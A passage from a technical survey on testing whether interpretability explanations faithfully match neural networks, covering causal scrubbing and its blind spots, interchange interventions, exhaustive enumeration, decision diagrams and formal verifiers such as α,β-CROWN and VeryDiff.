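| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally, without swaps | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they looked only at the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

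Here 0 percent means the loss when the induction heads receive a different text (0.213) and 100 percent means the normal loss (0.160), so the shares aren't comparable with those for parentheses. The researchers preferred the last explanation to the one that recovered 91 percent because it is more specific about what the heads do. In every row, the joint share is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate shares. Three parts that each look fairly good can therefore combine into a poor explanation, as they did in the standard one.

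In a later comment on the original post, one of its authors calls these results negative and says they led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later. According to another comment on the post, explanations of networks trained on modular addition did well on the same kind of test. The method can apparently tell better explanations from worse ones, which is useful even when no explanation does well.

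### How a wrong explanation gets a high score

Redwood Research states that the test may not reject a false explanation. This is partly because it checks a weaker claim than the one in the explanation. For example, an explanation might be that some activation represents "the first number is above 3". The test checks only whether inputs with the same value of that feature are interchangeable at that point in the network, not how the activation encodes the feature.

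Palumbo and colleagues discuss an example of this from Scheurer and colleagues (2023). A network receives two positive numbers, x₀ and x₁, computes 1/x₀ and 1/x₁, and checks whether 1/x₀ is smaller. The explanation is that the network directly checks whether x₀ is larger than x₁. Every swap that keeps x₀ the same also keeps 1/x₀ the same, so causal scrubbing can't distinguish the explanation from what the network actually computes. The two always agree on positive numbers, so a researcher who cares only about outputs can accept the mistake. But if x₀ is 2 and x₁ is −1, the explanation gives yes and the network gives no.

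More serious mistakes can pass because of *cancellation*, in which scrubbing improves some outputs and worsens others by the same amount. The flawed threshold above is one case. For another, take a network that should add three digits and a final number that is either 1 or −1, but whose total is always 2 too high. According to the explanation, the final number doesn't matter. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces it at random:

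- in half of the runs the replacement is the same number, and the error remains 2;
- in a quarter, −1 replaces 1, and the error falls to 0;
- in a quarter, 1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the explanation recovers 100 percent of the performance although it leaves out a number that affects every answer. In a more extreme case, the task is to return x₁ XOR x₂, the network returns x₁, and the explanation is that it returns x₂. Both are wrong on two of the four inputs, and scrubbing doesn't change the error rate. This is less likely with a network that makes no errors, because scrubbing then has nothing to improve.

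An explanation can also omit a part of the network that suppresses a rule of thumb where the rule doesn't apply. Redwood Research notes that if the rule works on every test input, the suppressing part only does harm, so leaving it out makes the explanation look better than it is. Drawing inputs separately can similarly raise the score by breaking up noise that several activations normally share.

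The dataset also limits what the test can show. Each swap requires another input with exactly the same feature value, and for a detailed feature there may be none. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions, which probably occurs only once in a large collection of web pages. If two features always occur together in the dataset, the test can't show which one the network uses. If they nearly always occur together, mistaking one for the other will barely lower the score.

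### Scoring the worst swap

Because errors can cancel in an average, one could instead score an explanation by the worst swap it allows. In the adding network, the worst swap produces an error of 4, compared with the normal 2, so the explanation fails. Redwood Research suggests a related contest in which an opponent may add detail to the explanation wherever this changes the scrubbed behavior most. Anyone defending the explanation then has to include every mechanism that matters, because the opponent will expose any that are missing.

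A perfect result on the worst swap would prove much more than a perfect average. One permitted swap replaces everything before the output with its values on another input for which the explanation gives the same answer. If no such swap in the domain changes the network's output, the network gives the same answer to all inputs that share an answer under the explanation. Running the network on one input from each of these groups, which takes two runs for a yes-or-no task, then shows whether its answers match the explanation's. If they all match, the network and the explanation are functionally equivalent.

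The worst swap is hard to find. The most detailed parenthesis explanation combines up to 51 inputs from a dataset of 100,000, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ combinations before the restrictions on matching features. A search that finds no harmful swap is therefore inconclusive unless a mathematical bound covers the combinations it skipped. The worst case is also less informative while an explanation is still being revised, because it doesn't show whether one combination fails or most do.

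### Swaps that should change the answer

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged. An *interchange intervention* makes a swap that should change the output, then checks whether the output changes to the predicted value.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and according to the explanation it first computes S = x + y and then S + z. The researcher runs both the network and the explanation on (4, 5, 6), where S is 9, and saves S and the activation that supposedly represents it. The researcher then runs both on (1, 2, 3), replacing the new values of S and the activation with the saved ones. The explanation now gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the network also gives 12, the trial counts as a match. If it still gives 6, the chosen activation doesn't pass the sum on to the output. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of trials that match.

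The test belongs to causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully simplifies a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the theory and proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

Because each trial compares the network's output with the explanation's, errors in opposite directions don't cancel. The adding network that is always 2 too high would fail nearly every trial under the explanation that omits the final number. As Palumbo and colleagues point out, the test still can't distinguish 1/x₀ from x₀. The sixteen XOR circuits also pass. Changing v₁ affects the network's output exactly as the v₁ explanation predicts, and changing v₂ affects it as the explanation "v₂ XOR v₄" predicts. Each explanation is right about the components it includes but wrongly treats the others as irrelevant, when they only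 cancel each other out. Interchange interventions on the included components never test for this error.

The researcher also has to guess which activation corresponds to S. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, testing the wrong correspondences can mean missing a structure that is there. A low score may therefore come from a bad match between the two graphs, even if the proposed algorithm is right. A high score covers only the input pairs tested, and a million inputs give a trillion ordered pairs for each activation.

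### Checking each step and the whole chain

Neither kind of swap directly compares the values inside the network with the values in the explanation. Palumbo and colleagues do this with their two sets of translations, from activations into symbols and from symbols back into activations. They set out four axioms, each of which must hold at every step i with probability at least 1 − ε on a random input:

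- *Prefix equivalence:* run the network through step i and translate its activations. The result equals what the explanation computes through step i, starting from the original input.
- *Component equivalence:* translate the network's activations from just before step i, and apply only the explanation's step i. The result equals the translation of the network's activations just after step i.
- *Prefix replaceability:* compute steps 1 to i with the explanation, translate the result into activations and let the network finish. The final output is the same as usual.
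- *Component replaceability:* do this for step i alone, and let the network compute all the others. The final output is again the same.

Tests of single steps do limit the errors of the whole chain, but only weakly. Suppose that each of k steps fails component equivalence on at most a share ε of inputs. On an input where no step fails, the explanation has the right symbols after step 1, so step 2 starts correctly, and so on to the end. The chain can go wrong only where at least one step fails, and the share of such inputs is at most

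> ε + ε + … + ε = kε.

With ten steps and ε = 1%, the chain is right on at least 90 percent of inputs. In the earlier example of twenty steps that each fail on 5 percent of inputs, the upper bound on the share of inputs with a failure reaches 100 percent. These figures alone can't give a better bound, because each step might fail on a different twentieth of the inputs. About 64 percent of inputs would meet at least one failure if the failures were independent, and only 5 percent would if they all fell on the same inputs, but testing steps one at a time can't distinguish these cases.

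Replacing one component at a time can also miss errors when two components carry the same information. The network can use either one, so a wrong description of one has no visible effect while the other is intact. Palumbo and colleagues sketch a further axiom that covers every combination of replacements, but they know of no efficient way to check it, since n components give 2ⁿ combinations.

In Palumbo and colleagues' explanation of the 2-SAT network, 34 neurons process the list of clauses from the first layer. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active. Their simpler description of the neurons gives each one a list of assignments, any of which activates it. Their more complicated description is a decision tree, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The percentages below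 are upper confidence limits for the chain up to each step.

| Explanation up to | Internal values differ | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The list of clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| The neurons, as decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| The neurons, as lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple lists are the better explanation of the final answers but clearly the worse explanation of what the neurons do, with a mismatch on up to 31 percent of formulas. A researcher who tested only outputs would have chosen the less accurate description of the mechanism.

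The translations also strongly affect the results. The figure of 0.004 percent depends on treating "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or x₀" as the same clause, and it rises to 85 percent if the order counts. This is probably harmless, since the order hardly affects the later part of the network. To translate the neurons' symbols back into activations, Palumbo and colleagues set each active neuron to 2, although they count a neuron as active from 0.5. Without this boost, the final answer changes on up to 25 percent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the lists. The low error rates therefore apply to the explanation combined with translations that the researchers had adjusted to make it work.

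The other network Palumbo and colleagues tested adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. In the published explanation, the network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, uses trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum, and picks the answer that fits best. The researchers found no mismatch in their tests, which put an upper limit of 0.034 percent on the mismatch rate.

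This result depends largely on what counted as a match in the middle step, where the values are continuous. Two internal states counted as equal if both had the same effect on everything that followed. When the values were instead rounded to one decimal place, the upper limit on the mismatch rate was 100 percent. The perfect result therefore supports the explanation's account of what the middle step contributes to the answer, but it is much weaker evidence about the exact numbers the network computes there. The final answers could have been checked on every input, because the network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and reaching a limit of 0.034 percent already takes about 8,900 tests without a mismatch.

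## Running every input in a finite domain

If a domain is finite and small enough, a program can run the network and the explanation on every input and compare their outputs, so nobody has to infer anything from a sample.

### The procedure

The network that adds modulo 113 makes a convenient example.

1. Define the domain by a rule that settles, for any possible input, whether it belongs. Here the rule is "all ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112".
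2. Calculate the size of the domain from the rule, before generating any inputs: 113 × 113 = 12,769.
3. Generate the inputs and check the list. If every entry obeys the rule, no two entries are the same and the total is right, nothing is missing.
4. Run the network and the explanation on each input, and apply the chosen definition of agreement.
5. Store every disagreement with both outputs, and confirm that the number of completed comparisons equals the size of the domain.

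The last count matters because a crash that skips a batch of inputs would otherwise look like agreement. Invalid outputs can also go undetected. If a calculation returns "not a number", the test "is the difference greater than the tolerance?" is false, so a program that stores only the cases where it is true will miss the failure. A safer program tests whether the difference is at most the tolerance and stores every case where that test is false.

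For a language model, the rule must also specify whether the inputs are texts or sequences of tokens. GPT-2 normally reads "the" as one token, but a list of all token pairs also includes "t" followed by "he", which the tokenizer would not produce from ordinary text.

A complete run over a finite domain checks the explanation against the network on every input, so it needs no input distribution, confidence level or assumption of independence. The result holds even if researchers built the explanation from the same inputs, which would invalidate a sampling bound. An unfinished run can disprove the match by finding a counterexample, but it can't prove it. Running the inputs in random order is a useful precaution, because the inputs checked before the run stopped can then be treated as a random sample.

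The result is established only for the software and hardware used in the run, since rounding can differ between machines. On that setup, trusting the result mostly means trusting a short program. Specialized verifiers are more complicated, and *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools in the annual verification competitions have repeatedly reached incorrect conclusions.

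### A complete run for an aircraft system

Rounding can make some continuous domains finite. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applied this to networks that advise drones how to avoid collisions. The inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds. A rounding step before the network moves each input to the nearest point on a grid, which leaves 860,672 possible inputs. One processor core ran all of them through a small network in 0.384 seconds and through a larger one in 0.866 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes a network's internal calculations, took 171 seconds to check a single safety property of the larger network.

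Jia and Rinard trained both networks to imitate a table of recommended actions, so they could also compare each network with the table on every entry. The larger network recommended the same action on 98.54 percent of entries, which leaves about 12,600 disagreements. This rate is exact for the grid, but it applies to the network with the rounding step, so it holds in flight only if the aircraft uses that step too.

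The method only requires running the network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) points out that it therefore works for networks of any size, structure or layer type, and that graphics processors can run the inputs in large batches.

### What it costs

The number of inputs is the obstacle. The times below assume 100,000 runs per second, whatever the network.

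| Check | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, all pairs | 12,769 | 0.13 seconds |
| The same network, one internal swap for every ordered pair of inputs | about 163 million | 27 minutes |
| GPT-2, all sequences of two tokens | about 2.5 billion | 7 hours |
| GPT-2, all sequences of three tokens | about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 40 years |
| GPT-2, all sequences of four tokens | about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 million years |

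With a thousand processors, checking every three-token input would take about two weeks, but checking every four-token input would still take 2,000 years. A smaller vocabulary makes the check much faster. Gross's *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* reports running a network that picks the largest of four numbers on all 16,777,216 possible inputs.

Restricting the domain to variations of one sentence may still leave too many inputs to run. If each of 20 words has five interchangeable forms, there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ versions. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, rule out enumerating synonym combinations for this reason and instead enclose them all in a continuous region that a verifier can analyze as a whole.

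### Covering the domain with fewer runs

Inputs don't need separate runs if a proof shows that the network must treat them alike. Suppose that swapping the two input numbers never changes the network's answer or the explanation's. Running one order of each pair then covers both, which reduces the number of runs from 12,769 to 6,441. The proof has to come from the network's weights or structure. A network trained to add may not give the same answer in both orders, even though addition does, and testing a few hundred swaps leaves the other pairs unchecked.

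Raising the first number by 1 and lowering the second by 1 also leaves the correct answer unchanged, and 113 runs would be enough if the network had this symmetry. The check can't assume that it does, because the main purpose of the check is to find out whether the network gives the same answer to all pairs with the same sum.

Attention sometimes provides a symmetry that can be proved. A head adds up contributions from the positions it reads, so Somani describes attention as a calculation on an unordered collection. In a one-layer network without position information, the order of the earlier tokens can't affect the answer at the last token. For four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, this reduces the number of inputs to check from 16,777,216 to 2,928,640. The last token can't be swapped with the others because the head's query is computed from it. The symmetry holds exactly only in exact arithmetic,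 since a computer may round a sum of three or more numbers differently when their order changes.

The structure may also show that some inputs have no effect. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) studied a network that takes black-and-white 16 × 16-pixel images. Because of the size and spacing of its filters, 87 pixels along two edges never affect the output, which reduces the cases from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁶⁹. That is still far too many to enumerate, but such steps can be enough for a small circuit. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) describes a trained circuit for the relation "has a father", chosen as an example because it is small. Only seven of its 12 active hidden nodes could affect the output, and four of its inputs were always equal. Dropping the other five nodes, merging the equal inputs and filling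 in constant values turned the circuit into a formula without approximation.

A network may also split into parts that pass on only a few possible values. Suppose two parts each read ten binary inputs and pass on three bits, and a last part combines the six bits. Running the whole network on every input takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, but running each part separately on every combination of its input bits takes only 1,024 + 1,024 + 64 = 2,112. If the explanation splits in the same places and matches each part on all these combinations, it matches the whole network, because no part introduces an error. A mismatch in the last part may not be a counterexample for the whole network, though, since the earlier parts may never produce that combination of bits.

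The same approach reduces the number of runs needed to test internal swaps. Before attention mixes the positions of the modulo-113 network, the activation at the first number's position depends only on that number. It has at most 113 possible values, so trying each one in every input takes about 1.4 million runs instead of 163 million. After the positions mix, an activation can have a different value for every input, and this reduction may disappear.

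### Decision diagrams for binary networks

If all inputs and activations are 0 or 1, every neuron computes a yes-or-no function. Shi, Shih and colleagues give the example of a neuron with inputs A, B and C that outputs 1 when

> 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52.

There are only eight input combinations, so this is the same as requiring A or B to be 1 when C is 0, and both to be 1 when C is 1.

A *binary decision diagram* stores such a rule as a flowchart that tests the inputs in a fixed order, with every path ending in 0 or 1. The program that builds it merges identical parts and removes tests that don't affect the result. Müller, Qayyum and colleagues explain in *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models* that this is useful for checking hardware because two circuits compute the same function exactly when their reduced diagrams are identical in structure. A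 researcher can compare a network with its explanation in the same way, by building a diagram from each with the same order of inputs. If the diagrams differ, a further diagram for "the two outputs are different" contains all the counterexamples and gives their exact number.

Merging can save an enormous amount of work. To decide whether at least 50 of 100 inputs are 1, it is enough to keep track of how many have been 1 so far. The diagram needs 2,550 nodes, although there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. In networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, every neuron reduces to a count of this kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, used this to build diagrams for whole networks, one block of layers at a time. For each block they consider only the values that the previous blocks can produce. These are their results for digit-reading networks on the full domain:

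| Binary inputs | Neurons in hidden layers | Possible inputs | Time | Diagram nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 512 | about 0 s | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 0.78 s | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 65,536 | 28 s | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 10,925 s | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | over 8 hours, stopped | – |

At a million runs per second, close to the speed of Jia and Rinard's larger network, enumerating every input would take less than a tenth of a second for the 16-input networks and 19 hours for the 36-input network. The diagram took three hours for the 36-input network, which is a modest gain. That network also recognized only 27 percent of digits.

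Decision diagrams do much better on some far larger problems. For a network that takes 784-pixel images, Zhang and colleagues covered every image that differs from a given one in at most six pixels. This took four minutes on average for about 3 × 10¹⁴ images. Shi, Shih and colleagues covered all 2²⁵⁶ possible images for a network that tells 0 from 1 with 98.7 percent accuracy. They used a more compact relative of the decision diagram, which needed 5,900 nodes. The network's small filters probably helped, because each early neuron depends on only nine pixels. The result applies to the network after they replaced its smooth activations with yes-or-no steps, not to the network as trained.

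Weights with many digits quickly make the method impractical, because the diagram must track more possible sums. When Shi, Shih and colleagues compiled single neurons with 256 inputs, all ten attempts ran out of memory at five digits of precision, although two digits were enough for 98.6 percent accuracy. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size, and finding the best order is a hard problem. Müller and colleagues add that construction can take exponential time even if the finished diagram is small. *QVIP* (2022) concludes that decision diagrams can hardly be extended to activations with more than two values.

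In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon report more recent timings for compiling networks with one hidden layer of ten neurons. Compilation took 3.5 seconds with 15 input variables, 102.5 seconds with 20 and 2,693 seconds with 25. At a million runs per second, running the largest network on all 33.6 million possible inputs would take 34 seconds. Because compilation becomes so slow, Brassart and Simon compile only small helper networks that handle the easier decisions, and leave the rest to a large network that they don't verify.

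### When the list is not the domain

Repeated inputs can make a run look more complete than it is. The circuits in Somani's pilot matched on all 128 rows, but counting the distinct prompts would have shown that there were only 16. For the later datasets, Somani recorded which templates the prompts covered and a hash of each prompt (a short code calculated from its contents), which makes repeats easy to find.

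A list of inputs without repeats is still a sample if the domain contains inputs that aren't on the list. Somani's run of 1,280 prompts is complete, for instance, but it would be incomplete if the domain were described as "quotation prompts" in general. The same applies to rephrased sentences. A program can list every version of a sentence made by replacing words with synonyms from a particular dictionary. It can't do this for "every paraphrase" because that phrase doesn't give a rule for generating them, so a thousand paraphrases written by a language model remain a sample however carefully someone checks them.

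The check also needs a rule for ties, because when two answers have exactly the same score, the choice between them depends on the software. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, the first of the tied classes wins, so their diagrams require a class to score higher than every earlier class but only at least as high as every later one. An explanation that settles ties differently will disagree with the network on those inputs. Near-ties cause no trouble during the run, but a slightly different calculation could reverse them, so it is worth storing the gap between the two highest scores for every input to show others which agreements are fragile.

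### A lookup table also passes

Someone could run the modulo-113 network on all 12,769 pairs, write down the answers and offer the table as an explanation. The table would match the network on every input, but it wouldn't show how the network adds. Gross makes this objection to existing measures of faithfulness, arguing that "I ran the model" is a perfectly faithful explanation but useless for many purposes. Checking every step, as Palumbo and colleagues do, doesn't remove the problem, because the table could also list the intermediate values and match those on every input.

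Partial tables are harder to spot. After each counterexample, a researcher can add an exception to the explanation, and on a finite domain the explanation will always pass eventually. "Adds modulo 113, except for these 40 pairs" may still be a good description of a network. With 6,000 exceptions it would mostly be a table, so the number of exceptions belongs in the report. A table can also be much larger than the network it is supposed to explain. In the collision-avoidance system, 45 networks totaling 2.4 megabytes replaced a two-gigabyte table.

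## Proving or refuting the match with a solver

Testing every input is impossible on a continuous domain and impractical on a very large finite one. A solver can sometimes still prove or refute the match, because it works on the formulas that define the network and the explanation, and a single deduction can cover infinitely many inputs.

### The query

The researcher gives the solver the limits of the domain D, the calculations of the network N and the explanation E, and the statement that the two outputs differ by more than the tolerance δ. The solver then looks for values that make all of this true at once:

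> Is there an input x in D with |N(x) − E(x)| > δ?

The query must ask for an input on which the explanation and the network disagree. If the result is "satisfiable", the solver returns values that include such an input, which is a counterexample. If the result is "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, so the explanation matches the network on the whole domain. A search for an input on which the two agree would usually succeed at once and prove nothing about the other inputs.

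Most of a network translates directly into linear formulas, because its layers multiply values by fixed weights and add the results. The usual exception is the *ReLU*, the function max(0, z) that produced both activations in the first example of a network. It consists of two linear cases:

> either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z ≥ 0 and the output is z.

Once the solver has chosen one case for every ReLU, only linear formulas remain, and fast methods can decide whether they have a common solution.

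### A fault in one corner of a square

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1:

> N(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y + 1000 · ReLU(x + y − 1.999)

The proposed explanation is that the network returns the larger input, max(x, y). The first two terms compute this maximum, since they give (x − y) + y = x if x is larger and 0 + y = y otherwise. The last term is zero unless x + y is above 1.999, which is true only in a tiny triangle at the corner (1, 1). At the corner itself, the last term adds 1000 × 0.001 = 1, so the network returns 2 instead of 1.

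The triangle has two sides of length 0.001, so it covers 0.00005 percent of the square. The chance that 10,000 random points all miss it is (1 − 0.0000005)^10,000, or about 99.5 percent. Starting at a random point and moving toward larger errors probably won't help either, because the error is exactly zero everywhere outside the triangle, so there is no slope to follow.

A solver doesn't depend on landing in the triangle. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two ReLUs give it four cases:

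| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Network's output | Larger input | Can the error exceed 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ y | x + y ≤ 1.999 | y | y | No, it is 0 |
| x ≥ y | x + y ≤ 1.999 | x | x | No, it is 0 |
| x ≤ y | x + y ≥ 1.999 | y + 1000(x + y − 1.999) | y | Yes, at (1, 1) |
| x ≥ y | x + y ≥ 1.999 | x + 1000(x + y − 1.999) | x | Yes, at (1, 1) |

The solver can stop at the third case and return (1, 1). If the tolerance were 1, all four cases would be impossible, because x + y is never above 2 and the error is therefore never above 1. The same search would then end in a certificate. (The maximum in the explanation also has two cases, which makes eight combinations, but four of them require x to be both at most y and at least y, and add nothing new.)

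### How tools avoid trying every case

Each additional ReLU doubles the number of cases. The collision-avoidance networks used in many verification tests have 300 ReLUs, which makes about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

An *SMT solver* has one part that chooses cases and another that checks whether the resulting arithmetic has a solution. If there is no solution, the solver records which choices caused the contradiction and skips every other combination that contains them. Suppose the example network also had a unit ReLU(x − 0.5). Its zero case needs x ≤ 0.5, which contradicts x + y ≥ 1.999 because y is at most 1. The solver can rule out this pair once, whatever the remaining ReLUs do. NeuralSAT, one of the tools tested in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combines this kind of learning with approximate bounds on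 the network's values.

*Bound propagation* instead calculates a range for every value in the network, layer by layer, without choosing cases. In the example, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second lies between 0 and 0.001, so the output lies between 0 and 3. Since the larger input lies between 0 and 1, the calculated range for the error is −1 to 3, but the true range is 0 to 1. The calculation can't prove that the error is at most 1 because it treats the y inside the first ReLU and the y added afterward as unrelated.

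Better methods keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. If z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

> u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

For z = x − y, this puts ReLU(x − y) between (x − y)/2 and (x − y)/2 + 1/2. Adding y puts ReLU(x − y) + y between (x + y)/2 and (x + y)/2 + 1/2, a band of width 1/2. If z has the same sign throughout the region, the ReLU is *stable* and needs no approximation.

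*Branch-and-bound* tools calculate bounds, split the problem where the bounds are too loose, and repeat this on each part. They can split on a ReLU's two cases or cut the input region into smaller ones. In the example, splitting on the first ReLU removes all its approximation at once. Cutting up the input square works less well. Suppose the task is to show that ReLU(x − y) + y and ReLU(y − x) + x, two formulas for the larger input, agree to within 0.01. On a small square of side h along the diagonal, bounding the two ReLUs separately leaves a possible error of h/2. Repeated halving makes this error small enough once h is 1/64, which leaves 64 squares along the diagonal to check. No finite number of halvings would prove exact equality this way.

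A *complete* tool always finds a proof or a counterexample, given unlimited time and memory. Splitting on ReLU cases can make a tool complete, because there are finitely many cases. Marabou, nnenum and α,β-CROWN can do this for ReLU networks. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presents VeryDiff, a tool for comparing two networks. VeryDiff is also incomplete, because it only splits the input region.

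Even a complete tool can run out of time. In a test reported by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries about image classifiers. About 5 percent of the queries timed out overall, and 14 percent did for one network. These classifiers were trained to be provably robust, so ordinary networks may well be harder to verify.

### Why hard cases will probably remain

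Checking a ReLU network on every input is difficult partly because the network can encode logic puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method. For example, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(q − p − r) gives 1 when the clause "p or not q or r" is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such unit for each clause of a formula and use further units to reject inputs other than 0 and 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when some permitted input makes the sum zero. One set of competition problems consists of 100 networks built this way, half from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one, so the organizers know the correct results in advance.

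Finding an input that violates a property of a ReLU network is *NP-complete*. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for all the other problems in the large class NP, and most researchers doubt that such a method exists. Comparing two ReLU networks is just as hard. Earlier work had shown this for networks whose outputs must agree within a tolerance, and Teuber and colleagues proved it for networks that must have the same top-scoring class. The opposite problem, proving that no violation exists, is *coNP-complete*, and such a proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

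These results apply to the worst case for networks with a fixed number of inputs. Many practical queries are much easier, particularly if most ReLUs are stable over the region.

### Comparing two networks directly

An ordinary verifier can compare two networks if the researcher joins them into one network that feeds the same input to both and subtracts their outputs. But bounding the two halves separately ignores how similar they are. Suppose a value between 0 and 10 enters both networks, and one multiplies it by 1 and the other by 0.99. The first output lies between 0 and 10 and the second between 0 and 9.9, so the separate bounds allow a difference from −9.9 to 10. The actual difference is 0.01 times the value, which is at most 0.1.

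In 2020 Paulsen and colleagues introduced *differential verification*, which bounds the difference itself at every layer, in a tool called ReluDiff. They followed it with a more precise version, NeuroDiff. If v₁ and v₂ are the values entering a linear step in the two networks, w₁ and w₂ the weights, and b₁ and b₂ the added constants, then

> new difference = w₁ · (v₁ − v₂) + (w₁ − w₂) · v₂ + (b₁ − b₂).

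The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other terms add the difference introduced at this step. Those other terms are zero where the weights and constants are equal. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference or reverse its sign, so the difference after it lies between zero and the difference before it.

VeryDiff applies the same idea to *zonotopes*, which write each value as a center plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so terms common to several values can cancel. It keeps one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference. Each ReLU in a corresponding pair may be always positive, always negative or unstable, and six of the nine combinations need no extra approximation for the difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through an example with a small network and an exact copy. The difference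 bound stays at exactly zero, whereas separate zonotopes accumulate errors and can't prove the match.

Teuber and colleagues compared networks with pruned versions of themselves, which is close to comparing a network with a circuit. These are the numbers of queries that each tool settled:

| Tool | Collision avoidance, proofs | Collision avoidance, counterexamples | Digit reading, proofs | Digit reading, counterexamples |
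|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 352 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 175 | 110 |
| Marabou | 110 | 109 | 10 | 24 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 0 | 103 |

VeryDiff proved the most matches but missed many counterexamples on the digit networks. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more of them because it has better methods for attacking a network with difficult inputs. It therefore makes sense to run a strong search for counterexamples first and a differential proof afterward.

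The advantage disappears if the claim is only that both networks choose the same top class. Near a tie, a tiny difference between the networks' scores can change the top class, so a bound on that difference doesn't prove that they agree. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, that the second network chooses the same class wherever the first is at least, say, 90 percent confident. At that confidence, the top score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If each score differs by at most 1 between the networks, the lead shrinks by at most 2, so the top class stays the same.

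For networks that classify particle jets at CERN, VeryDiff proved 77 claims of this kind and α,β-CROWN proved 18. The stated result should include the confidence threshold, because the threshold can exclude most of the domain. For three networks, both tools could prove a match only where the first network's confidence was at least 99.99999 percent.

Differential verification also depends on corresponding neurons having similar weights. Teuber and colleagues warn that larger weight differences may reduce the gain, and isolating a circuit by removing most of the network creates large ones. An extracted program may have no corresponding neurons. The two formulas for the larger input always agree, but the values entering their ReLUs, x − y and y − x, differ by up to 2, so tracking that difference doesn't help.

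*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes Emerge, a tool that checks whether two implementations of the same large model are equivalent without using numerical bounds. It uses rewrite rules to merge parts of the two computations that must give the same result, until the outputs merge too. This suits two programs that do the same algebra in a different order. But an extracted explanation usually matches a network because of the particular weights that training produced, so general rules of algebra are unlikely to prove the match.

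### What current verifiers can handle

The annual verification competition took place in July 2026 with 3,373 queries in its main track. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the four tools that settled the most and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
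| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, settled 94 percent of the queries. Vibecheck came close behind. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

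SuperSimple searches for a counterexample and then tries two versions of bound propagation, the second more precise, without splitting. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27 percent as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods helped mainly with proofs. The last column doesn't show how many of the errors were false proofs, which are the most dangerous kind for someone relying on a certificate. One set of problems now contains hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

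Many of the queries behind the 94 percent test whether a single network gives the same answer when an image changes slightly, so the figure isn't a success rate for checking explanations. The participants also vote on which sets of problems to include, and whoever proposes a set chooses its time limits. A new file format allows several networks in one query, which should make comparisons easier to state. The competition's vision transformers are much smaller than a language model, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and the queries let each color value change by at most 1/255 of its full range.

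### Circuits with a guarantee around chosen images

Hadad and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to search for circuits that provably match the network over a continuous region. The verifier takes one network at a time, so they combined the full network and a copy that keeps only the circuit into a single network. The inputs to the two parts depend on the guarantee they want to prove.

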